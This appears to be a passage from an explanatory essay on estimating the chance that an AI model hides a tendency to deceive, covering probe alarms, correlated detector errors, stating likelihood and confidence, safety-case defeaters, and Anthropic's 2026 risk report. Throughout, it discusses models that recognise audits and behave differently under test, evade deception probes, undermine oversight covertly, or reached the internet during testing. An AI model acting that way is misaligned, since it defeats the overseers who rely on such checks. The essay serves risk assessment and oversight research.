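Multiplying the ratios in the table assumes that each method makes its mistakes independently of the others. Suppose the company trains a second probe on the same data, with the same error rates, and it also raises an alarm. Multiplying by 8 again takes the probability from 30% to 77%. But if both probes react to innocent conversations about fraud, the second alarm was nearly certain after the first, so it adds little evidence.

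The correct ratio for the second alarm uses only models that set off the first probe. If the second probe goes off for 96% of the flawed models in that group and 80% of the sound ones, its ratio is 0.96/0.80, or 1.2, and the probability of a flaw rises only to 34%.

The second probe would be more informative if it didn't fire. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.04/0.20, or 0.2, which would lower the probability from 30% to about 8%. A near-copy of a test is therefore worth running mainly because its result might differ from the original's.

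A correlation between the two methods' errors, written *ρ*, is a convenient way to explore cases in between. When both probes have the same rates and the same correlation among flawed and sound models, the ratio for the second alarm is

(*d* + *ρ*(1 − *d*)) / (*f* + *ρ*(1 − *f*)).

This gives the original 8 with no correlation and 1 with complete correlation. Even a modest *ρ* of 0.28 reduces it to 2.4, which would raise the company's probability from 30% to 51%.

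That value comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested how often two AI models accept the same false statement. The study compared 15 open models on five datasets, using both the models' written answers and probes on their activations. Probes lowered the share of false statements that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were about as correlated (0.28) as those of the written answers (0.25). The company's two probes read the same model and learned from the same examples, so their errors may well be more correlated than those in the study.

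Choosing a checker from a different model family is a popular remedy. In this study, it lowered the correlation for one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false statements fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Accuracy mattered more than model family. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided about two votes' worth of independent information.

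To measure dependence directly, the company would run both probes on the same sound models and the same deliberately flawed ones, and count how often both are wrong. This takes many models. If the first probe wrongly flags 10% of sound models, testing 100 of them gives only about ten false alarms from which to estimate how often the second probe makes the same mistake. Individual conversations are far more plentiful, and testing the probes on them would at least show whether both tend to flag the same ones.

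Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that works without knowing the right answers. It pairs each statement with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two checkers both accept both statements, they share an error. The check misses cases in which both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one, so the proportion of shared errors it catches varies widely. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that it exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers and 5% to 77% of those made by probes.

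When measurement is impossible, assessors can list what the methods have in common. The probe and the autoencoder in the opening case read the same activations but learned from different data. A behavioural audit doesn't use the activations, so agreement between the probe and the audit would usually deserve more weight than agreement between two probes. The exception is when the model behaves differently under test, because every result from the test conversations, internal or behavioural, may then be unrepresentative.

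### Where the prior comes from

The 5% starting point, or prior, affects the answer as much as any of the findings.

| Prior | After the alarm | After the empty search | After a clean audit | After a clean audit that a flawed model would recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 30% | 18% | 8.5% | 17% |
| 20% | 67% | 51% | 31% | 50% |

A developer's own record is the obvious source of a prior, but it is short. If a company has released 12 models and found no serious hidden problem in any of them, the true rate of such problems could still plausibly be as high as 22%. It is also hard to say which past models are relevant, because a new model may be far more capable or come from a different training process. The record also counts models with undiscovered problems as successes.

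Assessors can also count the same evidence twice without noticing. If someone chose a prior of 5% partly because the model had behaved well in early tests, and the behavioural audit repeats those tests, the good behaviour lowers the estimate twice. This is easier to catch if assessors write down the prior and their reasons for it before anyone sees the new findings. Several people can each write down a prior separately, and if one writes 1% and another 20%, the final answer should show both.

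### Uncertain error rates

The detection and false alarm rates are estimates too. Suppose the company's 10% false alarm rate came from testing the probe on 20 sound models, two of which set it off. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. With a 5% prior and *d* held at 0.8, the probability after an alarm could then be anywhere from 12% to 77%.

An assessor who needs one figure should average the possible false alarm rates first, then divide the detection rate by that average. Averaging the ratios would overstate the strength of the alarm as evidence, because very low false alarm rates produce very large ratios that pull the average up. A rate of 1.2%, for example, gives a ratio of about 65. If all rates seemed equally likely before the test, the average after two alarms in 20 is about 14%. The probability after the alarm is then 24%, down from the original 30%.

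More testing would narrow the range only if the test examples are correctly labeled as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack enough examples they can confidently label, and that the proposed workarounds are useful but insufficient alone. For example, most of the models in the planted lies that Cooney and colleagues examined may not have believed the opposite of what they wrote, so their statements may be mislabeled as lies.

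### Searches that nobody reports

Interpretability researchers can run 20 searches in an afternoon and show their colleagues only the one with a striking result. If each search has a 5% false alarm rate and the false alarms are independent, a sound model will set off at least one search 64% of the time. The likelihood ratio of "at least one search found something" is therefore at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, even if a flawed model always sets one off. That raises a 5% prior probability that the model is flawed to less than 8%. Someone who heard only about the successful search and assumed a likelihood ratio of 10 would arrive at 34%.

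The likelihood ratio has to account for the whole process that produced the report, including what the team would have reported if the results had been different. Reviewers can reconstruct that process if the team logs every search and sets each search's threshold beforehand. Searches that found nothing also count as evidence against a problem, but they count for less if they tend to miss the same problems.

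A team can make a related error by collecting evidence until it looks bad enough to report, then stopping. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) addresses this in a different kind of audit, which checks whether a company that serves a model's outputs reports them faithfully. The auditor computes a likelihood ratio for each output and multiplies the ratios together, assuming that the model answers different queries independently. If the auditor raises an alarm only when the running product reaches 20, the chance of ever accusing a faithful company is at most 5%, however long the audit continues.

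This guarantee would be attractive for monitoring a released model, but it requires known probabilities for a faithful company's outputs, and nobody has the corresponding probabilities for an honest model's probe scores. It also fails if someone leaves out the unremarkable results.

### Explanations that nobody listed

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list, so any possibility left out gets none. The opening case lists only two hypotheses, that the model has a serious hidden problem or that it is sound. The model might instead have a quirk that nobody has described, which is neither deception nor ordinary good behaviour.

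Suppose the company assigns 10% to this possibility, 5% to deception and 85% to a sound model. It can't estimate how likely a probe alarm would be under an explanation it hasn't identified, but it can test the extremes. If the alarm is as unlikely as it is for a sound model, the probability of deception is 30%, as before. If the alarm is as likely as it is for a deceptive model, the probability of deception falls to 20% and that of the unknown explanation rises to 39%. In that case the company should investigate what the model is doing, because safeguards against deception might not help.

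Anthropic's risk report claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. It lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and models copying themselves to outside computers, and argues that the risk from anything else is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* calls this argument unsatisfying because, on its reading, the company tried its best to think of pathways and these were the ones it thought of. But it is hard to see what stronger argument anyone could give. A company can at least record how often real incidents fall outside its earlier lists, and use that rate to set the probability it reserves for unlisted pathways.

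### A Bayesian audit of a model's objective

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) used Bayes' rule to infer what objective a model seems to follow. They paired a baseline model's answer to each prompt with the answer from a version trained further to avoid toxic text. They then looked for a scoring rule that would explain why the trained version's answers differed.

The rule is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text. If *s* is the amount by which the trained model's answer outscores the baseline's, the probability of preferring the trained model's answer is

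1 / (1 + e^(−*αs*)),

where *α* is a constant. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Many sets of weights explain the same answers, so the method keeps a probability distribution over all of them. It updates this distribution in five rounds, and each round's result becomes the next round's prior.

On a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model, the distribution narrowed in every round and the predicted probabilities came to match the outcomes better. Bou and colleagues also trained the baseline model on the inferred objectives. The first round's objective led the model to game the score with repetitive and cut-off text, but those from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true objective did. The researchers knew the true objective because it was a toxicity classifier they had supplied. The method also worked on a helpfulness dataset, though less well. It predicted the preferred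 answer about 73% of the time, and a larger model barely improved on this.

The framework therefore estimates which simple scoring rules could explain the difference between two models' answers, and how uncertain that estimate is. It does not give the probability that a model has a serious hidden problem. A motive that never affects the sampled answers cannot affect the result. The calculation also treats the pairs as independent, so the distribution can keep narrowing as more pairs are added, even if they all miss the same behaviour. The method's uncertainty rose sharply on text unlike its training data, which gives some protection, but a hidden motive may not involve unusual text.

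### Should assessors state a number at all?

The best argument for explicit numbers is that people combine evidence badly in their heads, and a calculation shows where they disagree. Two assessors who both call the risk "low" may hold priors of 1% and 20%. If they write these down, they can argue about the prior, and if they agree on it, they can identify which likelihood ratio they disagree about. Explicit numbers also make the opposing results in the opening case manageable, because nobody has to decide which tool is right.

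Anthropic's risk report partly turns its findings into a probability. According to the same blog post, the report splits the expected harm into several kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product of three factors, but it rates most of the factors with phrases such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied. The post describes the attempt to formalise the risk as welcome but many of the arguments as hand-wavy.

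The best argument against numbers is that a calculation makes guesses look like measurements. Every input in the opening case was invented, and a real company would have good data for perhaps one or two of them. People will repeat the 8.5% figure in summaries and meetings without its assumptions, and anyone who wants a lower figure can get one by adjusting the prior. The range also leaves out the possibility that nobody listed the right hypothesis. Critics have some experimental support too, since a procedure based on the rules of probability did not make people more accurate in the study by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin.

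A company that releases the model without giving a number still faces the uncertainty, and it has acted as if the probability were low enough. The objection is decisive against a single figure with a decimal point but much weaker against a range that comes with its assumptions. A developer has good reason to publish such a range and treat it as a summary of the argument. Whether 8.5% or 17% is too high for a release depends on how much harm the problem could do.

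Even rough numbers can help the company choose how to use its two weeks. Finding out if a flawed model would recognise the audit would show whether the probability is nearer 8.5% or 17%. But the probe has been tested on only 20 sound models, which leaves its false alarm rate so uncertain that the probability could be anywhere between 3% and 43%. The company should therefore test the probe on more sound models first.

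## Stating how likely a claim is and how sure the assessors are

The company's assessors now have a rough probability that their model is deceptive, and they must report it to executives who did none of the calculations. Many people in their position would write "low" or "unlikely" instead of the number. US intelligence analysts learned in 1951 that readers easily misunderstand such words.

### What "serious possibility" meant

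In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia before the end of the year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This was their office's 29th estimate, so Kent began to wonder whether they had really agreed on the earlier ones.

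Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to match phrases to numbers. They began with 11 phrases but found the distinctions finer than the evidence could justify, so they started again from the numbers and settled on five bands. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted analysts to use it without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct".

Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", objected that artificial definitions would give language false precision. They could also argue that many readers would miss the intended meaning no matter how carefully analysts wrote. Kent accepted the second point with regret and stopped trying to have the chart printed in every estimate.

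The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, later made a likelihood scale compulsory. The current text of its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, divides the scale into seven bands. Analysts may use either of two sets of terms for the bands but should avoid mixing them.

| Terms in Directive 203 | Probability | Closest band on Kent's chart |
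|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not, 2–12% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | No separate band |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Probably not, 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Chances about even, 40–60% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Probable, 63–87% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | No separate band |
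| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain, 87–99% |

This scale suits questions such as whether a government will fall, but it is too coarse for rare disasters. A 4% chance of catastrophe counts as "almost no chance", and a probability of one in 10,000 has no term. The company's two estimates from the previous calculation, 8.5% and 17%, would both be "very unlikely", although the difference between them could affect the release decision.

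The same directive also requires analysts to keep likelihood apart from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence concerns the basis for that judgement, including the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. If a report said "We have low confidence that the model is unlikely to deceive users", some readers would conclude that deception is likely, when the writer only meant that the evidence was limited.

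### Two claims at 10%

Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance of a serious hidden problem in each of two models. For the older model, the estimate comes from several methods whose error rates the company has measured on many sound and flawed models. For the newer one, it is an experienced researcher's guess.

If the company had to decide about both models today and the possible harm were the same, it would have no reason to treat them differently. People who build a model may be too optimistic about it, so the guess might be biased, but the remedy for a known bias is to correct the 10% itself.

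The difference matters if the company can wait. Another test of the older model would mostly repeat what the company already knows, and might leave the probability at 9% or 12%. Now suppose the company tests the newer model with a method that catches 83% of flawed models and wrongly flags 9% of sound ones. An alarm would raise the probability to about 50%, and no alarm would lower it to about 2%. The chance of an alarm is about one in six, so the possible results average out to the starting figure:

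1/6 × 50% + 5/6 × 2% = 10%.

The possible estimates after the test must average out to the current estimate, because a company that expected the test to raise its estimate on average should have raised it already. A week's delay could therefore change the decision about the newer model but probably not the decision about the older one.

### Three meanings of confidence

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" can mean three different things, which analysts should report separately.

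How sure the assessors can be depends partly on the reliability of the available evidence, which is poor in the opening case because the company has tested its probe on only 20 sound models. Another factor is the range of reasonable opinion, meaning how far apart informed people could be after seeing the same evidence. Two of the company's assessors might start from priors of 1% and 20% and still disagree widely after seeing it. The last factor is responsiveness to new information, or how far the estimate could move if the company kept investigating. The two models at 10% differ in this respect.

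These properties often go together, but not always. A team whose members all trained at the same laboratory may agree closely even with very little evidence. Everyone may be unsure whether a model has a hidden behaviour that appears only under future conditions, yet no test available this month would help much. In that case, "low confidence" would be a poor reason for a short delay, because the company would learn almost nothing by waiting.

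Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the distinction on national security professionals, who responded differently to each kind of confidence when evaluating high-stakes decisions. In another experiment, inexperienced forecasters could consistently tell the three kinds apart. Both results suggest that assessors can use the distinction when someone spells it out, but not that readers would infer it from the words "medium confidence". Guidance within the US agencies has stressed the quality of sources, but some versions also consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. An AI developer has particular reason to include deception, because a model that detects a test can distort many findings at once.

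The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, combines two of these meanings. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Agreement roughly corresponds to the range of reasonable opinion, but the scale does not show how much further research could change a finding.

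Printing both the evidence and agreement ratings helps readers. A reader who sees "limited evidence, high agreement" can tell that a team's consensus might come from a shared assumption, but would miss this if the report said only "medium confidence." The company's probe alarm would rate as limited evidence and low agreement.

Climate authors mostly attach probabilities to findings they have high confidence in, and can leave the rest unquantified. A developer can't do the same, because it must release the model or hold it back even when the evidence is poor, and either choice implies some judgment about how likely the claims are.

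### How readers interpret the words

An early survey, reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents mean, but much disagreement about other expressions. Later experiments tested whether publishing definitions resolves this disagreement.

Defining phrases such as "very likely" by numerical ranges only partly ensures that readers understand them as intended. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues reported a study in which people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports containing such phrases. Most took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions.

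Numeric ranges help readers most when they appear right beside the phrases they define. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the terms in Directive 203. On average, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time without definitions and 66% of the time when the range followed the phrase in brackets. Opening a table of definitions in another window, or hovering over the phrase to see its range, was not substantially better than having no definitions. A glossary at the front of a 186-page risk report would probably not help much either.

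David Mandel and Daniel Irwin (2021) compared expressing likelihood in words, in numbers and in both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers alone worked as well as the combination, and both worked better than words alone. This suggests that the common compromise of keeping the phrase and adding a number has no advantage over giving the number alone, although the phrase did no obvious harm.

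Expressing probabilities in words is especially risky when the outcome would be catastrophic. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. A reader may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability in a claim about sabotage than in a claim about formatting errors, even if the assessors meant the same number.

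Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. This contradicts the common objection that numbers make decision makers too bold. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the less accurate ones. Numbers seem to help the people who read an assessment more than the people who write it, so a developer also needs a record of how accurate its assessors have been. These experiments show how well a message gets across, not whether its content is right, and none of them involved AI developers.

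### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change could mean that Anthropic thought harm was more likely, that it had become less sure of its assessment, or both.

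Anthropic's explanation suggests that the increase in its risk rating reflects how sure it is of its assessment. The Next Web quotes the company as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and attributes the increase to uncertainty rather than new evidence. Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi (2026), similarly writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's claims lead to a very low risk, and that it then chooses "low" out of caution.

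But uncertainty and probability are hard to separate here. According to thezvi, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. An expected value already includes the chance that Anthropic's arguments are wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if the arguments are sound and 5% if they are not. If there is a 2% chance that they are unsound, the overall probability of catastrophe is about 0.2%. If the incidents raise that 2% to 10%, the overall probability triples to about 0.6%, even though the estimate based on the arguments alone is still 0.1%.

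The incidents also make it less plausible that Anthropic would notice other misconduct, because models had reached the open internet during tests and the company didn't notice until it went back through its records. The most natural reading is that Anthropic lost some confidence in its argument and so raised its overall estimate. If it instead left the estimate unchanged and added a margin for caution, "low" now mixes likelihood with confidence, and readers can't tell how much it reflects each.

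The higher rating also has a simpler explanation. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. As thezvi points out, the total risk can't be "very low" if one part of it is "low".

The two ratings also describe slightly different things. Anthropic's February report concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6 and counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of harm. The August assessment covered the more capable Mythos 5 and Model 2, and excluded innocent mistakes. Even if both ratings had been precise numbers, readers would have needed an explanation of these differences before comparing them.

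A different correction in the August report is easier to interpret, because the old and new ratings cover the same date and Anthropic named the fact that changed its mind. The company had discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback contractors for 11 months. The Next Web reports that Anthropic therefore raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

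Neither the summary table in the February report nor the main claims in August attach a number to "low" or "very low". Anthropic did give a figure for severity in February, saying it was prioritising threats that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. For likelihood, it gave two example situations, one in which harm would be "very unlikely" and one in which it would be "highly plausible". The terms also overlap. The February table rated three of the four risks "very low", with "but not negligible" added for two of them, yet the sentence below it called all four "low".

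Without numbers, a risk label can change independently of the estimated risk. In April, Anthropic kept the label "very low" for Mythos Preview although it thought the risk had risen. In August, it raised the label although it thought its arguments probably still supported the old one. According to The Next Web, Claude's review of the report said that senior people at the company argued on both sides of the August change. Their disagreement is useful evidence of the range of reasonable opinion, which a one-word label can't convey.

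The steps of the argument are vague in the same way. Anthropic concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". That would mean 5–20% under Directive 203 and 0–10% on the IPCC's scale, though Anthropic may well have meant something far lower. It supports the conclusion with four claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each line of evidence alone would lower a reader's estimate of the probability of such misalignment from 50% to 30%. Four independent lines would lower it to about 3%, but if all four repeated the same observation, it would stay at 30%. Readers can't check which figure is closer to the truth when the claims and the conclusion are rated only in words.

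In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". This is a better example because it gives the level of risk and the uncertainty separately. To be complete, it would also need a numerical range and a reason for the uncertainty.

### A model statement for the probe alarm

The company in the opening case can write such a statement from its invented figures. It starts from a prior of 5%. Because the probe's test was small, it uses an average false alarm rate of about 14%. It does not know whether a flawed model would recognise the behavioural audit, so it gives both possibilities equal weight, which makes the audit's detection rate 35%. The likelihood ratios for the alarm, the empty feature search and the clean audit are 5.9, 0.53 and 0.68. Their product is about 2.1, which raises the probability from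 5% to 10%. Assessors who started from 1% and 20% would arrive at 2% and 35%.

| Part of the statement | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The version of the model proposed for release has a serious hidden tendency to deceive its users. |
| Probability | About 10%. Assessors' own estimates range from 2% to 35%, mainly because they started from different priors. |
| Confidence | Low. |
| Reason for the confidence level | The probe's false alarm rate comes from only 20 sound models. Nobody knows whether a flawed model would recognise the audit. The calculation assumes that the methods make their mistakes independently and that the model is either deceptive or sound. |
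| Main evidence for the claim | The probe flagged more conversations than sound models usually produce, and nobody has found an innocent explanation. |
| Main contrary evidence | A search of the model's features found nothing resembling deception, though the dictionary may lack the relevant feature. The behavioural audit was clean. |
| What would change the estimate | Testing the probe on 80 more sound models. If none sets it off, the probability rises to 34%. If 18 do, it falls to 7%. Learning that a flawed model would recognise the audit would raise it to 13%, and learning that it would not would lower it to 6%. |

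The probability and the confidence level have separate rows so that each can change without the other. If none of the 80 additional models sets off the probe, the company will be more confident in its estimate and also more worried about the model. An executive who saw only "more confident" might take that as a reason to release the model.

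## Using interpretability findings in a safety case

The company estimates, with low confidence, a probability of about 10% that its model is deceptive. That doubt is serious if the company's argument for release relies on the model's honesty, but it matters less if the argument relies mainly on monitoring, unless a deceptive model could fool the monitoring.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

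A claim in a safety case is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the model does not deceive its users". Evidence is a test result, record or observation. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, justifies a larger claim. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the claim about the whole system at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the tree. The idea comes from philosophy. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, adapts it for engineers and sorts defeaters by what they attack. Suppose a company cites a clean behavioural audit as evidence that its model is honest. If a customer then catches the model lying, that is a rebutting defeater, because it attacks the claim. If the grading program crashed on a tenth of the transcripts, that is an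 undermining defeater, because it attacks the evidence. If the model recognised the audit, that is an undercutting defeater, because the results may be accurate but the conclusion no longer follows from them.

If the grading program breaks, the company can rerun it in an hour, but rerunning doesn't help if the model recognises the audit every time.

### One alarm in three roles

The company in the opening case might argue as follows:

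- A. The model is safe enough for general release.
  - B. It has no serious hidden tendency to deceive its users.
    - C. It deceived nobody in several thousand test conversations. (Evidence: graders read the conversations and found no lies.)
    - D. It behaves in real use as it does in tests. (Evidence: a trial in which staff used it for ordinary work.)
  - E. If it did deceive users, the company would notice before serious harm occurred. (Evidence: tests of the monitoring system, which includes the probe.)

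B needs both C and D. A needs only B or E, although a cautious company would want both. The probe alarm can enter this tree in three places.

| Role of the alarm | Where it enters | What it does there | What the company must know about the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct support | E | If staff find a real lie in a flagged conversation, the alarm is evidence that the monitoring works | How often it catches lies that nobody planted |
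| Check on behavioural tests | C | It gives a reason to think the graders missed something | Whether it catches lies that readers miss |
| Defeater | B | It suggests that the model may be deceptive | How often it flags sound models |

The same alarm can therefore strengthen one claim and weaken another. A lie that the probe caught and the graders missed would support claim E, refute claim C and cast serious doubt on claim B. A company that reported only the support for E would mislead readers about its model, even though what it said about its monitoring was true.

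If the probe had flagged nothing, the company could have cited that result as direct support for B, although it does not know how often the probe would detect a flaw that arose by accident. Citing a result as direct support is the most ambitious use of interpretability. In 2024 Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, published sketches of three possible components of safety cases for more capable models, one of them based on interpretability.

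When the probe is used as a check, it only has to help the company decide how far to trust several thousand clean conversations, not establish whether the model is honest. The experiments that suppressed evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview served the same purpose, giving Anthropic a reason to trust its deception scores somewhat more and its misuse scores somewhat less.

### Resolving a defeater or explaining it away

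Someone at the company will probably suggest that the probe is reacting to conversations about fraud. That explanation could be right, but it resolves the defeater only if the company tests it in a way that could have proved it wrong.

Suppose a deception probe flagged 40 conversations, 31 of which discuss fraud, and the proposed explanation is that the probe responds to the topic of fraud rather than to lying. If so, it should flag honest conversations about fraud far more often than similar honest conversations about other subjects. The company collects 200 of each from a model it trusts, and the probe flags 30 of the fraud conversations and two of the others. This is good support for the explanation, but the explanation doesn't cover the nine flagged conversations that don't discuss fraud, and a model can also lie while discussing fraud. Someone still has to compare what the model wrote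 in the original 40 conversations with the records of what it did.

One way to explain the alarm away is to say that "probes are noisy." That explanation would fit any flags in any conversations, so no result could count against it. Retraining the model until the probe stops firing is worse. The training may remove the deception, or it may teach the model to represent deception in a form that the probe cannot detect, and the company no longer has a working probe to tell which happened.

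If the company can't resolve the defeater in two weeks, it can narrow B, for example to "the model has no serious hidden tendency to deceive users in the customer service tasks we tested". It also has to narrow A then, because an argument about customer service cannot justify general release. Otherwise, the company can leave the doubt in the case as an open item, recording who accepted it and why.

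### How confidence passes up the argument

When a conclusion needs several claims to be true at once, confidence falls at every step. If it needs five independent claims and each has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77.

With 20 such claims it is 36%. To have 95% confidence in all five together, the company would need about 99% in each.

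The 77% figure is the probability that all five claims are true, assuming they are independent. The model could still be safe if one of them is false, so the probability that it is safe is at least 77%, provided that its safety follows from the five claims. Without independence, the joint probability could be as high as 95% if the claims would all fail for the same reason, and it would be 75% if no two of them could fail together.

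For alternatives such as B and E, assuming independence usually understates the risk instead. Suppose the company is 90% sure of B and thinks its monitoring would miss 20% of deceptive models. If the two are independent, the chance that the model is deceptive and goes unnoticed is 10% × 20%, or 2%. But a model that deceived the graders in testing is probably better than average at deceiving monitors. If the monitoring would miss 60% of such models, the chance is 6%.

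In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that confidence in a safety case cannot be reduced to a single number. They propose assessing a case from three perspectives. The positive perspective concerns whether the evidence is strong enough and the argument logically sound. Their standard for this is indefeasibility, which means that assessors should be able to conclude that no credible new information would overturn the decision. The negative perspective covers the defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong) that people looked for and how they resolved each one. The third perspective is residual doubt, which covers the remaining risks that someone has consciously accepted.

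Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to attach probabilities to evidence and combine them up the tree, but the result is one measure among several. A case could score 90% because the team looked hard for defeaters and resolved most of them, or because nobody looked.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, of NASA, are more sceptical. In a 2017 review of proposed techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments, they found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents had mostly shown that a technique gave a plausible answer on an example they had chosen. Graydon and Holloway came up with other examples where the techniques gave implausible answers.

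Suppose a safety case covers ten hazards, and the team is 99% confident that it has controlled nine of them but only 10% confident about the tenth. Averaging these figures gives a reassuring 90%, while multiplying them gives 9%. If any one hazard could cause a disaster, the average is useless, and a reader who saw only the final figure would not know which calculation produced it.

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried out the Assurance 2.0 approach on an argument that an AI model lacked the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. To get probabilities for the lowest claims in the tree, they had language models play all the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, read one another's anonymized reasons, and then revise their estimates.

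Using a panel of models makes the procedure inexpensive, and other people can repeat it and read all of its reasoning. But the estimates may still be inaccurate. Models tend to share errors, so the panel may agree for poor reasons. Running it on a relative of the model under assessment adds another problem. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but the attempt exposed weaknesses in the safety case that they could then fix. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. For a company with two weeks, setting those priorities may be the best reason to do the arithmetic.

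### Anthropic's August argument

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is the most detailed public example of such an argument for current models. Cotra complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. The report's misalignment section partly meets this standard, because its eight main claims are numbered and many have numbered subclaims.

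Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it already knows about and kinds it doesn't, and divides the unknown kinds again. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, so testers should come across it. Context-dependent misalignment appears in so few situations that they might not. For each kind, the risk is

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

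Anthropic rates the factors as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

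Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough pathways to catastrophe, and Claim 8 is that nobody is likely to have caused misalignment deliberately. Claim 1, which has no cell in the table, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities for undermining the company's oversight.

### How the other claims depend on Claim 1

Four claims support Claim 3. One is that earlier Anthropic models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment, which is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed it. Another comes from experiments in which the company deliberately trained models to be misaligned and found their behaviour easy to spot, but this is weak evidence about a model that can hide its misalignment. The other two are that training these particular models is unlikely to have produced such misalignment without signs of it during training, and that the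 alignment assessment would probably have found it. Both also assume that the misalignment would have been visible.

Claim 2 depends partly on nobody having observed covert misalignment. Claim 4 repeats much of Claim 3's reasoning with less confidence. Claim 5 requires Anthropic to catch a model misbehaving. As thezvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

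An invented calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose Claim 1 has a 90% probability of being true.

| | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of unknown pervasive misalignment | 1% | 10% |
| Share of the harm that safeguards miss | 20% | 80% |
| The two multiplied | 0.2% | 8% |

Weighting the bottom row by 90% and 10% gives about 1%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the column in which Claim 1 is false. Averaging each row first and then multiplying gives 1.9% × 26%, or about 0.5%. This halves the estimate because it treats the factors as independent, even though the same hidden ability would make misalignment both harder to find and harder to stop.

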